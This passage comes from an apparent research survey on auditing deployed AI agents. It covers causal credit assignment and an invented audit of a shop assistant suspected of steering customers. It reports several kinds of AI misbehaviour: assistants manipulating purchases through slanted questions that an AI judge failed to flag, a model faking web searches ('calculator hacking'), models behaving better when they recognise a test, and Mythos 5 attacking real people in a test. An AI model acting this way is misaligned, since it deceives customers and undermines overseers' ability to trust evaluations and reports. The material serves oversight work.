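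|---|---|
| The patient's condition | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later decisions | 19.1% |

The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might bear 73.5% of the blame for the action, excluding the AI's 26.5%. This is a reasonable use of the method, but the calculation doesn't determine whether she should have predicted the responses.

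They then examined 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success in a failed run by at least 80 percentage points. Adding up the separate effects through the AI and the clinician could misestimate the agents' part by up to 95%. The clinician's Shapley share fell as she trusted the AI more, and reached zero when she never overrode it. In a smaller set of 437 actions, a few states usually received most of the credit for the environment's part.

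In the other experiment, a language model directed two actors that delivered coloured objects across a grid. An actor lost points for crossing a coloured area, but fewer if its object matched the colour. The researchers asked what would have happened if the second actor had disobeyed an instruction and picked up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model would then have sent that actor to a different delivery point. Changing the object but keeping the old route would have taken a green object through a pink area and lost many points, so the simpler way of measuring the environment's part failed here.

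The results also show two weaknesses. First, the method gave the second actor all the credit for the agents' part and the language model none, because the language model couldn't affect the grid directly. But its new instruction changed the actor's route, so an auditor looking for the source of a decision would need to trace the instruction separately. Second, the method divided the environment's part among four coloured cells with the same average penalty, but gave the earlier ones more credit because their penalties were less predictable.

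### Skill and luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit for one run among its actions. The method replays the run with some actions replaced by those of a baseline policy, and the value of a set of actions is the reward lost by replacing them. Each replay reuses the recorded events until it leaves the recorded path, then draws fresh noise.

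Their simplest test is a game in which an agent's first action chooses between skill and luck. If it chooses skill, its last action determines whether it wins. If it chooses luck, a coin toss decides and the last action does nothing. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the baseline picks every action at random. Working through the replays gives these credits:

| What happened | First action | Last action |
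|---|---|---|
| Chose skill and won | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Chose luck and won | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chose luck and lost | −0.25 | 0 |

When luck decides the outcome, the last action correctly gets no credit. The credit for choosing luck also averages to zero over wins and losses. But in a single lucky win, the first action gets twice as much credit as in a skilled win. That is defensible as an account of what caused that win, but it would be a bad guide to whether the agent chose well.

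The baseline matters here too. In another test, an agent took 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With random actions as the baseline, every step received similar credit until the door was open, after which the credit tapered off. When the baseline was an agent that could navigate but couldn't use the key or the door, the steps after the door opened received almost no credit.

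Li and colleagues designed the method mainly to train agents. With noisy rewards, agents trained with it learned to choose skill more reliably than those trained with any other method tested. Without noise, several of the other methods did as well or better.

### When a person ignores a warning

In 2011, UBS reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised trades. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) asks whether people should always have to resign in such cases, since many warning systems give a lot of false alarms.

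Their earlier measure of a person's responsibility is an average over many decisions. For a single decision, they propose two others. The first measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the person:

share = D(all, machine) / [D(all, machine) + D(all, person)]

"All" stands for the probabilities that a rational person would assign using all the information, while "machine" and "person" each stand for those based on that source alone. D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If both sources lead to the same conclusion, the person's share is 50%. The earlier measure would attribute all the information they share to the machine.

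The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was:

reasonableness = exp(expected utility of the chosen action − expected utility of the best action)

In one example, a machine warns a person that an item is a genuine signal. The chance that the warning is right is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on the person's own evidence alone, and 8% based on both. The person's share of the information is 79%. She rejects the warning, but the warning turns out to be correct. Rejecting it had an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it, so her decision has the maximum reasonableness of 1 despite the bad outcome.

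Separating a bad decision from a bad result is valuable, but the score for any choice other than the best depends on the units used for payoffs. Accepting the warning would have scored almost 0 because it was 16 points worse. With the same payoffs in units 100 times as large, the gap would be 0.16 and the score 0.85. An auditor should therefore report the difference in expected payoffs, which has a clear meaning in any unit.

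### Different counterfactuals from the same data

The answer of 5 degrees for the server hall assumed that the noise would have been the same whatever the agent did. Suppose instead that the noise reverses its sign when the cooling is at or below its usual level. Because positive and negative noise are equally likely, this model predicts the same distribution of temperatures as the first for every combination of load and cooling. Neither the logs nor an experiment that set both load and cooling could distinguish the two models. But in the hour in question, the reversed noise would have brought the temperature deviation to 4 − 1 = 3 degrees, which isn't enough to trigger the alarm.

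A third possibility is that each level of cooling has its own independent noise. Li and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they draw fresh noise for a changed action:

| Assumption about the noise | Deviation if A had been 0 |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 5 |
| Reverses its sign | 3 |
| Independent for each level of cooling | 4 on average |

Li and colleagues point out that their assumption doesn't limit which environments the method can handle. That is enough for training an agent, but an incident report depends on what the assumption supplies. An auditor would need to know what the noise was to choose among the three answers. If a door sensor shows that someone let in warm air, 5 degrees is the most plausible answer.

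Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that higher noise never moves an outcome down a chosen ranking. For the sepsis simulator they had to choose the rankings themselves, and five other random choices led to similar conclusions. This supports their average results, but it doesn't show that the answer for any single patient would stay the same with different rankings.

### Replaying a language model

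A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, and those random picks are part of the noise. Rerunning the model with fresh picks skips the first step of counterfactual reasoning, so it shows what the agent tends to do in a situation rather than what the agent would have done in the run under investigation.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database, and an auditor suspects that a sentence in its instructions caused the deletion. She removes the sentence and reruns the agent, which does not delete the database this time. If the agent deletes the database in only 1% of runs with the sentence, this is very weak evidence that the sentence was the cause, because a rerun with the original instructions would probably not have deleted the database either.

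Saving the random numbers from the original run would only partly help. Two programs can assign the same probabilities to words but pick different words from the same random number, so the result of a replay after a change would depend on how the software arbitrarily turns random numbers into words. The websites and other agents the model dealt with may also have changed.

Many reruns can still bound the answer. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 10 of every 1,000 runs with the sentence and 1 of every 1,000 without it. At most 1 of those 10 deletions would have happened anyway, so at least 9 depended on the sentence. If the reruns match the original conditions and nothing else distinguishes this incident, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent would not have deleted the database without the sentence. This bound holds for any causal model, but rates of 1 in 1,000 take many thousands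 of runs to estimate well.

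## Choosing and combining measures in an audit of a deployed AI system

An auditor can correctly get 0, 0.46 or 1.66 bits for the same cooling agent, depending on which measure she uses. She should choose a measure based on the question she has to answer, then check that she has the access needed to use it.

| Measure | Question it answers | Access needed | Cooling example | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
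|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Do the agent's actions help predict the variable? | Logs | 0 bits | A screen that displays the heat load | A perfect controller |
| Effective empowerment | How much information do its usual actions carry? | Logs | 0 bits | An agent that wanders off its task | A power it never uses |
| Empowerment | What could it change? | Simulator, or trials of every action | 1.66 bits | Power over things nobody cares about | Effects outside the target variable |
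| Average causal effect | How far does an action move the average? | Randomisation | −1 degree per degree of cooling | A lucky result among many tests | Effects that cancel out |
| Information flow | How much information would randomly set actions carry? | Randomisation | 0.46 bits | A random agent that looks like a controller | Rare actions with large effects |
| Causal strength | How much depends on this causal arrow? | Randomisation and a causal graph | 1.66 bits | A random agent that looks like a controller | A component with a backup |
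| Performative power | How far could a firm move people? | Randomisation | At least 2.4 degrees | Changes that do no harm | Bigger changes nobody tried |
| Disturbance test | Does the agent hold the variable at a value? | Live disturbance | Cancels extra servers but not a portable heater | Thick walls | Slow compensation |
| Goal-directedness (MEG) | How well does a goal predict its behaviour? | Simulator | 1 bit | A mere means to the real goal | A clumsy agent |
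| Plasticity | How much do observations determine its actions? | Randomised inputs | 1 bit | An agent that responds wrongly but reliably | An instruction present in every run |
| Intrinsic contribution | How much variation does it add itself? | Logs and a causal model | 0% | Inputs missing from the logs | A reliable controller |
| Shapley value | What is its share under an agreed rule? | Runs with each part removed | −4.5 square degrees | A part that any substitute could match | A controller, if the auditor uses only logged values |
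| Single-episode attribution | What did it cause this time? | Logs and a model of the noise | 4 degrees of cooling in one hour | A rerun that differs by chance | A cause with a backup |

*The values for MEG and plasticity are for the simplified hall with two heat loads.*

Logs are usually the easiest place to start, but finding no association between an agent's actions and the variable is not a reason to end the audit there. Comparing the logs with an experiment that sets the agent's actions can reveal more than either alone, especially when the results seem to conflict. If the actions don't predict the variable in the logs, but the variable changes when auditors set them, the agent may be cancelling a disturbance. If the actions predict the variable well but setting them doesn't change it, the actions and the variable probably have a common cause.

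### An invented audit of a shop's assistant

The shop and figures in this example are invented. The shop sells a basic and a premium phone plan online, and customers complain that its AI assistant steers them to the premium one. A regulator asks an auditor to investigate.

The regulator can act only against the shop's product as a whole, so the auditor defines the agent as the model, the shop's instructions to it and the software that runs it. Her target variable is whether a customer buys the premium plan within a week of first chatting with the assistant. She counts customers rather than chats because some people come back several times. Her baseline is the same model with neutral instructions to answer questions and compare the plans evenly. This comparison would miss steering that came from the model's training, because both versions would share it. Checking for that would take a third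 group of customers who chat with a different model.

#### Reading the logs

The assistant mentions the premium plan in 40% of its chats. Of the customers who hear about it, 21% buy it, compared with 6% of the others. But some of the customers who heard about the plan had asked about it because they already wanted it. When the auditor compares only customers who opened with similar questions, the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. Customers may still differ in ways that their messages don't reveal, so she treats the remaining gap as a reason to run an experiment.

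Logs may not even show whether the advice was good. In an example from Li (2026), *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries, but one is more comfortable and the other is better in some other respect. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the customer says comfort, and the assistant recommends the comfortable pair. This is good advice if the customer cares most about comfort. But a customer who cares most about the other pair's advantage, which the assistant never mentioned, would give the same answer and get the wrong headphones, and the transcript would be identical.

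Li also simulated 40 shopping cases in which the model that made the final recommendation wasn't told which product had a sponsor. It chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions designed to favour that product. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and rated every recommendation as consistent with what the customer had said. When it assessed the questions separately, it marked all 20 as failing to cover the real trade-off. The slanted questions came from a model explicitly told to leave out the rival's main strength. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed no choices. The auditor should therefore record what the assistant asks as well as what it recommends.

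#### Comparing it with a neutral version

Next, she randomly assigns each new customer to the live assistant or the neutral version, much as Powermeter randomised search pages. To detect a difference between purchase rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

customers. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,840 customers per group, while telling 11% from 10% takes about 14,750.

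Suppose she enrols 4,000 customers per group, and 12% buy the premium plan from the live assistant, compared with 10% from the neutral version. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.4, so the shop's instructions increase premium sales. Expressed as an information flow, the effect is only about 0.0007 bits, which few readers would take seriously. But the same effect means 20,000 extra premium contracts per million customers, so she should report it in percentage points.

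Real assistants can have much larger effects. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chat assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. An auditor could detect a difference of that size with about 30 people per group.

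Only 22% of the people whom the assistant tried to persuade noticed any bias. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, the people whom the assistant had tried to persuade were not significantly less likely than the others to keep the book. A shop therefore can't show that its assistant is unbiased by pointing to a lack of complaints or refunds.

#### Making the plan harder to find

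The experiment shows influence but does not establish steering. The assistant might mention the premium plan more often because the shop's instructions describe it first and at greater length. It would then do so whatever happened to sales, just as a sprinkler on a timer runs however wet the soil is.

To find out, the auditor moves the premium plan to the bottom of the web page for a random half of the customers in each group. In the neutral group, sales of the plan fall from 10% to 7%, which shows her what to expect if nothing compensates for the move. The assistant can respond only if it can detect the change, and in this shop it can, because its software shows it the page the customer is looking at.

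She also records how often the assistant brings up the premium plan unprompted, which is normally in 25% of chats. She leaves out chats where the customer asked first, because customers who can't find the plan are more likely to ask about it. These results would point to different conclusions:

| What she does | Influence without steering | Steering towards premium sales |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the live and neutral versions | 12% and 10% buy the plan | 12% and 10% buy the plan |
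| Moves the plan down the page | Live sales fall to 9% | Live sales fall only to 11.5% |
| Counts unprompted mentions after the move | Still 25% | 40% |
| Moves the plan and hides the page from the assistant | Still 25% | Back to 25% |
| Restores the page but forbids the assistant to name the plan | Sales fall to 10% | It asks about features that only the premium plan has, and sales stay near 12% |

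If the results match the middle column, rewriting the instructions to describe both plans evenly should solve the problem. If they match the last column, the shop has to find the instruction or reward causing the steering, because banning one sales technique may just lead the assistant to use another.

An auditor needs about 4,550 customers in each of four groups to show that sales fall less with the live assistant than with the neutral one, but only about 150 chats per group to detect a rise in unprompted mentions from 25% to 40%. An auditor with little traffic should therefore measure the assistant's behaviour directly.

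If an assistant already promotes the plan as strongly as it can, it cannot promote it more when the plan moves down the page, so this disturbance would not detect such an assistant. Forbidding the assistant to name the plan is a better test in that case, because it might still find another way to promote the plan.

#### Revenue and conversation length

The premium plan also brings in the most revenue and takes the longest to explain. An assistant steering revenue or conversation length could therefore produce the same results as one steering premium sales.

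The auditor has to distinguish between these variables. To test for revenue, she discounts the premium plan until the basic plan with extras earns more, and gives the assistant the new figures. If it switches to selling extras, it was probably steering revenue. To test for conversation length, she lets the assistant offer a button that buys the premium plan immediately. The assistant should offer the button early if it is steering sales, and keep talking if it is steering length.

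### Variables that nobody suspected

Complaints lead an auditor only to the variables that customers have noticed. She can look for others by comparing the live and neutral groups on everything the shop records. She can also look for variables that change less than they should, given their known disturbances, or have an AI model read transcripts for anything odd.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to audit a model before an AI company releases it. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that the audit would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it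 had searched the web.

The more variables an auditor checks, the more false alarms she gets. Suppose she compares 40 independent variables and the assistant affects none of them. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is an 87% chance that at least one will appear to differ. Lowering the chance to 0.125% on each variable would keep the overall chance below 5%, but telling 12% from 10% would then take about 8,100 customers per group instead of 3,840.

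It often takes less work to use one batch of customers to find possible effects and a fresh batch to test the most promising few. Suppose that in the first batch, customers of the live assistant cancel their plans less often. The assistant may be making it harder to cancel, or the difference may be chance. The auditor should write down exactly how she will count cancellations before she looks at the second batch. Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their forecasts and grading instructions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results they had set aside for comparison.

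### Monitoring the power that users keep

Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control when AI disrupts things, even if no AI gains control. For example, an assistant that loses cancellation requests leaves customers unable to cancel, but may show no sign of steering in a disturbance test.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a monitor for this kind of loss, the satisfaction floor. It starts from a list of N goals that a customer might have and needs two statistics from the logs:

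- P is the share of visits in which the customer achieves the goal she came with.
- K is the average number of goals on the list that a visit satisfies, whether or not the customer wanted them.

A visit satisfies a randomly chosen goal with probability q = K/N. The floor compares the customers' success rate with this chance rate:

floor = P log₂ (P/q) + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

This is a lower bound on goal revelation, the number of bits that events reveal about what the customer wanted. Unlike the lower bound based on goal attainment, it allows one visit to satisfy several goals. It also doesn't require an estimate of how well customers would do if they had other goals.

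Suppose the shop lists eight goals, such as buying each plan, cancelling and getting a refund. Customers succeed in 90% of visits, and the average visit satisfies 1.2 goals, so q is 0.15. The floor is then 2.0 bits out of a possible 3. If an update to the assistant cuts the success rate to 60% and K stays the same, the floor drops to 0.8 bits, and the shop should find out why.

The floor can be above zero even if customers never get what they want, because wrong outcomes can still reveal their goals, as they did when the tea and coffee buttons were swapped. With P = 0 and K still at 1.2, the floor would be 0.23 bits. The shop should therefore also check that P is higher than q.

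The formula assumes that all the goals are equally common, so the shop should sample roughly equal numbers of visits for each goal. It should also ask customers what they want before the chat begins. Otherwise, an assistant that talked someone into the premium plan could get credit for giving her what she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the floor to train a system, because a measure becomes unreliable when the system is rewarded for scoring well on it. An assistant trained this way might learn to nudge customers towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

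### When the model recognises the test

The shop audit disturbs the assistant while it serves real customers. Auditors often have to use made-up customers on a test server instead, and current models often notice the test. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models.

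A model can recognize a test from its format alone. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but mislabeled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), added a line to one task's prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a single task.

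Tests can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test moved its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

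Developers' reports don't always give the size of the effect. Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked recognizing a test to a concrete choice. But, as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would have done otherwise.

If the shop's assistant doesn't compensate for a staged disturbance, it may have recognised the test, so this is weak evidence that it isn't steering. If it does compensate, the auditor shouldn't dismiss the result just because the assistant thought the customers were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In reruns, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It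 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results are still a reason not to assume that the assistant would steer equally often in the real shop.

The best remedy is to use disturbances that occur in normal operation. The shop sometimes changes its prices or redesigns its pages, and the auditor can compare how the live and neutral versions respond. If she has to stage a disturbance, she can start from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also built tests from summaries of tasks its own staff had given a coding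 agent.

Simulated conversations can still be misleading. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They also generated only one reply per conversation, so they could miss an assistant steering a customer over many messages.

The auditor can also measure how much the assistant's recognition of the test matters. She repeats the staged disturbance twice, once with a line that states the test's real purpose and once with a line that states a false one. If the assistant pushes the premium plan equally hard each time, its beliefs about the test are less likely to explain the result.

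### What auditors can get access to

The shop could carry out the whole audit itself because it has the logs and controls both the website and the assistant's instructions. An outside auditor usually has neither the logs nor the instructions, but she can recruit customers and give them a browser extension, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did for search engines. The extension could hide the assistant or move the premium plan down the page, but it couldn't replace the shop's instructions with neutral ones. It would also change only the customer's view of the page. The assistant would still receive the original, so it might not compensate for the change even if it was steering customers.

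She could also send in test customers with fixed preferences, as Li did in simulation. She would then know which plan was best for each, so she could tell good advice from bad. Their messages would have to look natural enough that the assistant wouldn't recognise them as tests.

Public data can partly replace private logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

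Some government auditors can examine a model before its release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) use AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models to track how easily a monitor could catch bad behaviour, and they find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. But an unreleased model has no public customers, so nobody can run a randomised trial of its effect on them. Developers have the widest access, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

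If the shop's auditor can negotiate only one kind of access, she should ask for random assignment to a neutral version of the assistant. More logs would make her estimates more precise, but they wouldn't remove the bias from a hidden common cause.
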